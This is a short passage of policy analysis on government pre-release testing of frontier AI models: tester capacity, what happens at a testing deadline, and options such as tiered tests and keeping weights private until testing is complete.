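Finally, the testers may have more models than they can test. If five developers each finished a new model every two months, they would produce 30 a year. A team that needed three weeks per model could test only about 17. Under OpenAI's plan, developers could release the rest without a completed government test, so the strength of the safeguard would depend on the testers' budget. But if every release had to wait for a test, a slow office could block useful models without judging them harmful.

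A joint procedure could reduce the amount of testing by requiring full tests only for the most dangerous steps. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that there are only about five frontier developers, so a government team might test their models faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. The rule at the deadline could also depend on whether the step is reversible. If the testers had not finished, the developer could offer a hosted model to a limited group of users but would have to keep the weights private until they had.
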